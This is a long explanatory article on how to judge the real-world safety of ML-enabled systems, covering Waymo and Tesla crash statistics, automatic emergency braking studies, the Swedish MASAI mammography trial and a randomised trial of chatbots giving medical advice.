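The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 it would expect from human drivers. It reports 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169, and these now make up almost half of its injury crashes. IIHS found the same pattern in its smaller sample. Waymo's rate of hitting the car in front was 91% lower than that of human drivers. A taxi can do less about an inattentive driver behind it, and Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower.

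Waymo (2026) also counts the 841 avoided injury crashes as at least 841 people spared from injury. This assumes that human drivers would otherwise have driven the same distance. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger.

Suppose half of Waymo's miles were driven without passengers, and every passenger would otherwise have driven a car. Human drivers would then have covered half the distance and had about 512 injury crashes. Waymo had about 183, so its service would have avoided 329 rather than 841. The figure would be higher if passengers would otherwise have hired a human driver, who also drives without passengers between rides. In both cases, the service would have reduced injury crashes. At an 82% lower crash rate, Waymo's taxis would have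 to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to be involved in more injury crashes than the human drivers.

### Which human drivers to compare with

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues therefore caution that a crash rate below this average doesn't make a driverless taxi "safe". Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring how its service changes current road safety. In simulations, Waymo also uses a stricter comparison, an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

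Comparing Waymo with attentive, sober drivers instead of the average driver would probably reduce its advantage considerably without removing it. If those drivers had half the average driver's injury crash rate, for example, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64%. The advantage would disappear only if their rate were about 18% of the average or lower.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites other critics who object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a human-driven fleet that includes many old ones. They think the result mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Swiss Re, an insurance company that worked with Waymo, tested this objection with liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of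 cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Drivers of these newer cars had fewer claims than the average driver, but the difference was far too small to explain Waymo's results.

Automatic braking alone can't explain them either. According to Waymo's page, it prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one in front, and these are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent only about one crash in eight. Liability claims mostly cover crashes for which the insured driver may be at fault, so the claims data are not directly comparable with Waymo's crash rates, which include crashes regardless of fault.

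### Harms that no crash rate records

Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, raises a third objection. He argues, Infobae reports, that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

Some dangerous behaviour doesn't end in a crash. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a post on a car news site, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles in late 2026 after eleven incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because the company has driven few miles on them, but even a crash rate that included freeways would not have counted these incidents, because none caused a collision. California's regulator nevertheless called the freeway operations an imminent hazard.

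The comparison also leaves out crashes that involve no contact with the taxi. If a taxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, Waymo doesn't count the crash. Police records of human drivers also omit vehicles that weren't touched, so the rule is fair, but the harm is missing from both sides of the comparison. This would affect the result if taxis caused such crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

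A crash rate also gives no extra weight to an especially alarming crash. In 2023, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. This counts as one event in a table of injury crashes, but it helped to end Cruise's driverless service. NHTSA later found that the company had failed to report it fully. Regulators need incident reports for such cases, even though the reports are useless for ranking companies.

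### How many miles rare outcomes require

Deaths are the outcome that matters most and the hardest to measure. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher than r, it must drive so far without a death that this chance falls to 5%:

miles needed = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3.0 ÷ r

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this gives about 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* reports a recent American range of about 1.1 to 1.4, so that rate is at the lower end.

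The test is demanding even for a very safe fleet. A fleet with an 80% lower death rate than human drivers would average 0.6 deaths per 275 million miles, and would have a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. If a death occurred, the fleet would need to drive further to pass.

The requirement also depends on which human rate is used for comparison. The figure of 1.09 covers deaths on all American roads, including freeways. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets. This rate is higher partly because two drivers in the same fatal crash count as two involvements, which is the right way to count them in a comparison with a taxi fleet.

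| Fatal events so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo's 271 million miles nearly meet the original requirement, but they included deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes a pile-up in San Francisco that involved an empty Waymo and killed one person, and a crash in Arizona in which a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo. (A third death followed a crash in Dallas, outside the five areas.) Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include them.

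Two fatal crashes would be just too many to show that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate, even on the more favourable measure. At the human rate for city streets, its cars would be expected to have about six, and two or fewer would happen by chance about 6% of the time. This suggests a lower rate, but the newspaper's examples may not be a complete count. If there was a third fatal crash, the chance of seeing so few would be 15%. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

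When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that the company might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. At its recent pace of over 4 million miles a week, Waymo covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But it will use many software versions over those miles, so a count of deaths can't show whether any one version is safe before the next replaces it.

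Waymo also uses simulation to study fatal crashes, because measuring their rate on the road would take hundreds of millions of miles. It reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on assumptions about what the remaining human driver would have done.

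Waymo has already driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers on less rare outcomes. Over its 271 million miles, matched human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with an injury, 437 with an airbag deployment and 58 with a serious or fatal injury. Waymo had about 183, 80 and 3, respectively. Even allowing for chance, 3 serious or fatal crashes instead of 58 means a reduction of at least 85%, provided the human rate is right. For injury and airbag crashes, the human rate would have to be more than five times too high to remove the difference, and no known problem with the data would cause an error close to that size.

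The conclusion applies to Waymo's service as a whole, on the surface streets where it has operated. Results for single cities can still be uncertain. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, and a fleet just as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. The mileage is also not enough to determine how the taxis compare with human drivers on freeways or in snow. If a company doesn't publish its miles, outsiders can't calculate its rate for any type of crash, even common ones.

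## Crash records of driver-assistance features

Driver-assistance features, unlike the automation in a driverless taxi, run only when the driver chooses to use them. Drivers tend to use them on easy roads and take over in difficult moments, which can lower the features' crash rates even if they prevent no crashes. People who buy these features may also differ from other drivers in age, caution and the cars they own.

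The problem is worst for partial automation, which steers and controls speed continuously while the driver watches the road. Examples are Tesla's Autopilot and more capable FSD (Supervised), and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Active safety features such as automatic emergency braking (AEB) intervene only when a crash is near. Most drivers leave them on, so their effects are easier to measure.

### What Tesla counts as a crash

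Tesla has published its average miles per crash since 2018. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* gives Tesla's figures for the third quarter of 2025 as one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Autopilot cuts crashes per mile by 84%.

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined Tesla's reports from 2018 to early 2021. Tesla counted a crash if an airbag or other active restraint deployed, which Tesla said happens in nearly any crash at about 12 mph or more. It also counted a crash against Autopilot if the feature switched off less than five seconds before impact, but not if the driver took over earlier. If drivers took over more than five seconds before impact in 30% of the crashes that began under Autopilot, its recorded crash rate would be 30%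 too low.

No public record of human crashes uses Tesla's definition. Goodall looked for an equivalent in a study that recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars. Those drivers had 27 crashes with an airbag deployment per 100 million miles, and 668 that were severe or serious enough to report to the police. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had about 49 crashes per 100 million miles by Tesla's count. They would look nearly twice as dangerous as the average car when compared with the airbag rate, and almost 14 times safer when compared with the 668 figure. Goodall concluded that a direct comparison with the general public was impossible.

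### Adjusting for roads and drivers

Goodall could still compare Teslas with each other. In a small study of drivers around Boston, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of miles driven manually with active safety features. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In the study of 3,500 drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on freeways.

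The adjustment works like the one in the example with two roads. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its freeway crash rate, then

0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 23.9

which gives 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. National driving is 28% freeway, so Autopilot's rate with that mix would be 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6. The same calculation barely changes the rate for manual driving, from 48.8 to 49.5, because its mix of roads was already close to the national one. Autopilot's advantage that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Across all eleven quarters it shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot did worse than manual driving.

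The remaining 10% advantage depends on crashes being 2.01 times as frequent off the freeway as on it. If that ratio were above about 2.3, Autopilot's advantage would disappear. Tesla's more recent figures imply a ratio of 2.97 for its manually driven cars, and with that ratio Autopilot would have had about 18% more crashes than manual driving on the same roads. Tesla may define highways differently, so this doesn't show that Autopilot was more dangerous, but the old reports aren't enough to determine whether it helped.

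Age differences affect comparisons between Tesla drivers and the public. Tesla owners were mostly between 50 and 70, and few were young drivers, who crash most. Weighting the ages to match all American drivers raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. This adjustment hardly affects the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving unless Autopilot use varies with age.

Tesla also changed its past figures. In January 2023 it merged manual driving with and without active safety features into one category, and said it had also removed duplicates and crashes in which no restraint deployed. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compares the old and new figures. For the first quarter of 2021, the old figures were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 102.2 without them, and the merged figure was 101.6. This makes sense only if almost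 all manual driving was without active safety features. But Tesla's emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive, and a check of 659 front crash prevention systems at service departments found 93% of them on.

The revision increased Autopilot's apparent advantage for that quarter from 51% to 79%. In eight of the eleven quarters, the merged rate was higher than both of the rates it combined, which is impossible for an average unless the underlying crashes or miles also changed. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing data, but could not confirm any of them.

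### Tesla's current figures

Tesla now reports "major collisions" for FSD (Supervised), again based on restraint deployments. The table combines 2026 figures from Electrek and from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

| Driving | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.3 million | 0.19 |
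| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 0.45 |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 855,000 | 1.17 |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 660,000 | 1.52 |

Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on go eight times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle. But manually driven Teslas with active safety features go 3.3 times as far as the average, so FSD can account for at most a factor of 2.4. The rest of the difference comes from newer cars, different drivers and a different way of counting collisions.

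Tesla estimates the US average from the miles driven by all vehicles and the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. This count can include a car with a scratched bumper if the other car needed the tow, while a Tesla with the same scratch would not count as a major collision. The count also leaves out crashes that nobody reports to the police, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Tesla acknowledges that such limitations could make the average too high or too low, and considers the comparison within its own fleet the most direct.

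The government data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla's data do. Tesla therefore divides the US average using the ratio from its own manually driven cars, so its "US highway" figure adds no information about how other Americans drive on highways. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* notes that Tesla's collision rate is 2.97 times higher off the highway, whereas federal death rates are 1.92 times higher on rural roads. The two ratios measure different things, since rural crashes are often faster and more deadly, but Tesla's highway category may leave out dangerous rural roads. Koopman also calculates that FSD had covered only about 2,200 miles per equipped car. Tesla's American fleet drives roughly 10,000 manual miles per car each year, so FSD miles are a small share of the total, and one that drivers selected themselves.

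Tesla's best evidence comes from its application for approval in Europe. Tesla's *Article 39* compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, separately for each class of road. Major collision rates were 40% to 69% lower with FSD, based on nearly 2 billion miles in 2025. Splitting by road class removes the confounder that explained most of Autopilot's advantage, but it doesn't account for early takeovers or for remaining differences in weather, traffic and drivers.

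The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026. Its own assessment included a review of 1.8 million kilometres of data and over 1,000 test runs, according to EVwire. A manually driven Tesla with active safety features would average about 0.5 major collisions over that distance, so a review of this size could reveal dangerous behaviour but could not confirm a lower crash rate.

Critics can also make unfair comparisons. Electrek reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, about four times the human rate in similar conditions. As with Waymo, part of this difference may come from stricter reporting rules for automated cars.

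### Cars that crash less even where the automation is rarely on

Researchers can avoid the problem of when drivers switch a feature on by comparing all cars that have it with similar cars that don't. The Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, did this with insurance claims (summarised in IIHS, 2024). Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and AEB had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs with the same safety features had 13% fewer such claims, or 25% fewer if they also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Adding partial automation to the BMWs brought no significant further reduction.

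Even the improvement from 13% to 25% may not be due to the cruise control. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and worked over a wider range of speeds.

Insurance claims don't record the type of road, so parking-lot crashes could mask a benefit on freeways. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states and looked at crashes that partial automation might prevent. On freeways and similar roads, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist hit the car in front 26% less often per mile than Rogues with AEB alone. They also had 25% fewer crashes from drifting out of the lane than Rogues that had only lane departure warning and prevention. Both differences were at the edge of statistical significance.

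Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use the automation and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. If the automation were preventing the crashes, most of the benefit should have vanished. Instead, the reductions were larger:

| Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, compared with Rogues with crash avoidance features only | Freeways and similar roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
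|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car in front | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Drifting out of the lane | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

Better headlights may explain part of this difference. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them, and the difference in lane departures on freeways was greatest in the dark, at 43%. IIHS has found that headlights it rates acceptable reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% compared with those it rates poor. Owners who paid for the option may also have been more careful drivers. Cicchino found no significant difference in lane departures for BMWs.

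The check on slow roads has its own weakness, because Cicchino knew how far the cars had driven but not on which roads. If owners with ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on freeways than other owners did, the feature would look worse than it is on freeways and better than it is on slow roads, which could produce the pattern in the table.

A benefit would also be hard to detect because people use partial automation so little. In one study, drivers used Volvo's system for an average of 8% to 20% of their freeway miles, depending on the version. If such a system halved lane-departure crashes whenever it was on, and drivers used it for 20% of those miles, the cars would have only 10% fewer of these crashes. Cicchino's estimate for BMWs ranged from 32% fewer to 17% more, which is far too wide to detect a 10% reduction.

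IIHS concludes that partial automation is a convenience feature, like heated seats. This is a reasonable default assumption for buyers and regulators. The studies found no good evidence that partial automation affects crashes, but they don't rule out an effect, and they cover early systems, from model years 2013 to 2019.

*A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), a much larger study of newer cars, found a similar result for lane centring, one of the main components of partial automation. The study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data under the nonprofit MITRE Corporation. It found that cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping ran off the road 5% less often, and cars that also had lane centring did so 4% less often. However, the data showed only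 which features each car had, not whether they were switched on.

### Automatic emergency braking and crashes that stand in for miles

The evidence for AEB is much stronger. The feature is nearly always on, and it should mainly prevent one kind of crash, in which a car hits the vehicle ahead. PARTS matched equipment data for 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. Police reports don't give mileage, so the analysts used quasi-induced exposure, the method other researchers used for driverless cars when they lacked mileage data.

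The method starts with a crash type that the feature should prevent, here hitting the car in front. The analysts then choose a control crash that it should not affect, here being hit from behind. The control crashes stand in for miles. Dividing one count by the other gives a ratio for each group of cars:

| | Hit the car in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
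| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

reduction = 1 − (ratio with AEB ÷ ratio without AEB) = 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.76 = 58%

Cars with AEB are newer, and newer cars crash less anyway, which explains some of this reduction. The reduction fell to 49% (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%) after PARTS adjusted for the model year and type of car, the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, light, speed limit and other recorded factors.

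Quasi-induced exposure gives a biased estimate if AEB changes how often a car gets hit from behind, for example through abrupt braking. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checked this with mileage records for 8.6 million vehicles. Cars with AEB were hit from behind 6% less often per mile, so the method slightly understates the benefit. On the same sample, the estimated reduction was 48% with quasi-induced exposure and 50% with mileage. Correcting the first figure for the 6% gives 1 − 0.52 × 0.94 = 51%, which is close to the mileage figure.

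The agreement between the two methods doesn't rule out every confounder. A cautious driver who keeps a long distance from the car ahead will rarely hit it but can still be hit from behind. If cautious people were more likely to buy cars with AEB, both methods would overestimate its effect. This is less of a concern where AEB is standard equipment, because buyers no longer choose it separately. The Rogues in Cicchino's study provide a further check, since those with AEB had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on freeways than those without it.

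The comparisons so far remove different confounders:

| Comparison | What it removes | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with assistance on, against the US average | Very little | Roads, drivers, cars and the definition of a crash |
| Tesla with assistance on, against manually driven Teslas | The make of car and the definition of a crash | Roads, which owners use the feature, and when they take over |
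| The same comparison, adjusted for road type | Broad differences between roads as well | Weather, traffic, owners and takeovers |
| Cars with a feature against cars without it, per mile | Drivers' choice of when to use it | Owners' habits, other equipment and types of road |
| Quasi-induced exposure | Time spent in traffic, and recorded differences in driver, road and car | How carefully people follow other cars |

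AEB has also improved, reducing rear-end crashes by 46% in model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in model years 2021 to 2023. For rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries, NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports a 55% reduction. AEB was less effective in the dark, on wet or curved roads, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle or a large truck. Its effectiveness also fell by about four percentage points for every additional 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight.

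PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 495,253 rear-end crashes for conditions in which automatic emergency braking (AEB) might be less effective. Cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of the crashes on wintry surfaces, on curves and with older drivers. This is consistent with AEB preventing fewer crashes in those conditions, but the study did not measure effectiveness directly.

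### Pedestrians in daylight and in the dark

Estimates vary more for AEB that detects pedestrians. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries. The underlying study, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, compared cars with and without the feature on models where it was optional, which removes many differences between cars. It used both crashes per insured vehicle year and quasi-induced exposure.

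PARTS found a reduction of only 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 14%. Its raw counts show a 26% reduction, so adjusting for newer cars and other factors removed most of the apparent benefit. Being hit from behind is also a weaker substitute for exposure here, because a commuter on a crowded freeway has many chances to be hit from behind but meets almost no pedestrians. The feature probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

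IIHS found no difference in pedestrian crash rates between vehicles with and without pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) at night on roads without streetlights. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in these conditions, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). Even if pedestrian AEB prevented 30% of pedestrian deaths in all other conditions, it would prevent less than 20% overall. PARTS did not detect a difference in the feature's effect between light and dark, but it used a cautious statistical criterion and acknowledged that it may have had too few crashes to find one.

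### How well track tests predict crashes

A track test resembles a benchmark because every car faces the same staged situation. In one federal test, a car travelling at 45 mph approaches another travelling at 20 mph and has to brake without help from the driver. PARTS compared the results with real crashes and found that AEB was less effective than average in car models that failed the test. It found the same for a second test, in which the driver brakes too weakly and the car has to add force.

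Failing a test was therefore a useful warning, but the ratings did not reliably predict the exact size of the benefit. Models with no test result did better than the average for AEB, perhaps because of gaps in the carmakers' records. Models also differ in who buys them, so their crash records don't reflect braking performance alone.

A track test can also miss a weakness if it leaves out the conditions in which the weakness appears. After finding no benefit from pedestrian AEB on dark roads, IIHS introduced a night test. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only 4 of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests suggesting that high-visibility clothing can hide people from some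 cars' sensors. A car that brakes reliably for a test dummy in ordinary clothes might therefore fail to brake for a roadway worker in high-visibility ones.

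## Randomised trials: breast screening and medical advice

Careful drivers may choose cars with more safety features, and crash records can't fully separate the effect of careful driving from the effect of the features. A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets the system. Few ML-enabled systems have been tested this way, and most of those trials were in medicine.

### What random assignment balances

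Busy shifts could explain why patients with sepsis died more often when staff responded slowly to an alert. If a computer turns the alert on or off at random for each patient, patients on busy shifts are equally likely to be in either group. Randomisation also tends to balance the groups on age, severity of illness and factors that nobody recorded.

Randomisation balances the groups only approximately. If half of all patients arrive on busy shifts, that share will typically differ by about 7 percentage points between two groups of 100 patients, and by about 0.3 points between two groups of 50,000. A confidence interval allows for these chance differences, so small trials have wide intervals.

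Researchers preserve the balance between the groups by analysing every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the alert failed to run. If they dropped those patients and the alert failed mostly on busy shifts, how busy the shift was would again confound the comparison.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but a trial can still measure the wrong outcome. A trial that measures how soon patients get antibiotics doesn't show how many survive, and a trial that follows patients for two weeks misses harm that takes a year to appear. The result also applies to the version of the system that the researchers tested, which the manufacturer may have since replaced.

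### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is older software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The FDA first approved it in 1998, and by 2008 American radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. The early evidence on CAD came largely from reader tests, in which radiologists read old mammograms with and without the software.

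*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test of this kind with 19 radiologists and 120 cases. In 31 of the cases, doctors had diagnosed cancer after a screening that seemed normal. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. That was about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

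A quarter of the women in the test had cancer, which is far more than in real screening. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the percentages change by the same amounts, CAD leads to about 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The cancers in the test were unusually hard to see, so this figure only illustrates the effect of the base rate.

Large American studies later examined CAD in everyday use. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) found that radiologists read mammograms less accurately overall with CAD. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups.

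These studies were not randomised, so clinics that bought CAD may have differed from those that didn't. Lehman and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the same radiologists with and without CAD, and found that they missed more cancers when they used it. By then CAD had been in routine use for well over a decade.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether newer software could take over part of this work at four sites in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

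After a woman's mammogram, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 or more, and the radiologists switched on these marks after reading the images without them.

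The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did because they could see the scores. The radiologists therefore rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. The software failed to process 342 examinations in the AI group. Those women received standard reading but stayed in the AI group for the analysis.

The table combines these results with the later count of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one.

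| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) in 44% fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial is much better evidence than a reader test, because the radiologists were screening real women, cancer was as common as it normally is in screening, and the women were assigned to the two groups at random.

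The trial tested only one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, as Barcelona breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, found no other randomised trial that had shown an increase in cancer detection.

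### Why interval cancers matter more than detection

Finding a cancer helps a woman only if earlier treatment improves her outcome. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Doctors call the detection of such a cancer overdiagnosis, and a woman who has surgery as a result is worse off than if it had not been found. In a trial that measures only the number of cancers detected, each overdiagnosis would count as a success.

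Interval cancers are a closer measure of harm, because screening didn't catch them in time. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, about 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, and they tend to be aggressive. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that women with interval cancers die more often and need more invasive treatment than women whose cancers are found at screening.

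MASAI's main outcome was therefore the interval cancer rate, which took two more years of follow-up to measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if this interval ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which it did.

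The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's title, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, is therefore too strong. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

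Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5%, or 338 of 420 cancers) than without it (73.8%, or 262 of 355). But sensitivity here is the share of all cancers that screening found, so overdiagnosis would raise it too.

The table shows that the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening than the other group but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which makes 65 more cancers in total. If each extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have become an interval cancer, the AI group should have had 76 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of women with cancer, and a gap of 65 would arise by chance in only about one in 50 trials.

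Many of the extra cancers may be ones that would have appeared at the next screening or later. If so, the AI group should have fewer cancers in future rounds. If it doesn't, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation. The types of cancer found so far are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into nearby tissue, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of non-invasive cancer. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The ASCO Post that studies of future screening rounds are needed to understand the long-term benefits and risks.

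Deaths from breast cancer among all the women in each group would be closer still to the operational variable. Survival time after diagnosis is a poor substitute because earlier diagnosis can lengthen it without delaying death. If a woman would die at 70 whether doctors found her cancer at 66 or at 64, the earlier diagnosis would raise her recorded survival from four years to six. Older trials have shown that mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer, so better reading could plausibly reduce them further, but no trial of AI-supported reading has yet measured this.

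Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening. This is defensible on present evidence, because in the trial AI saved radiologists a lot of time without significantly increasing false alarms or interval cancers.

### A new version of the software

MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial program. Version 2.1 became available in December 2024, more than a year before the results on interval cancers came out. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, ran both versions on 117,709 old examinations from Norway.

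| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for all cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Cancers found at screening that got the highest score | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers that got the highest score | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| False alarms by radiologists that got the highest score | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |

The new version has the better benchmark score, but the gain comes from cancers that radiologists had found without AI. Compared with the old version, it raised 23 interval cancers to the highest score and moved 24 from the highest score to a lower one. It also flagged more of the radiologists' false alarms.

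A hospital therefore can't assume that version 2.1 would reduce interval cancers more than version 1.7. The comparison also doesn't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. It is still useful because it required no new patients and would have exposed a serious decline in performance.

### Medical advice from chatbots

Unlike the radiologists in MASAI, most people who ask a chatbot about a headache can't judge the software's suggestions for themselves. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether such people benefit from the medical information a chatbot can provide. The researchers preregistered the trial, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data.

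In one trial, 1,298 adults in the UK received descriptions of medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

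| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. A benchmark that gives the model the full scenario would not have revealed this result, which is a problem of construct validity.

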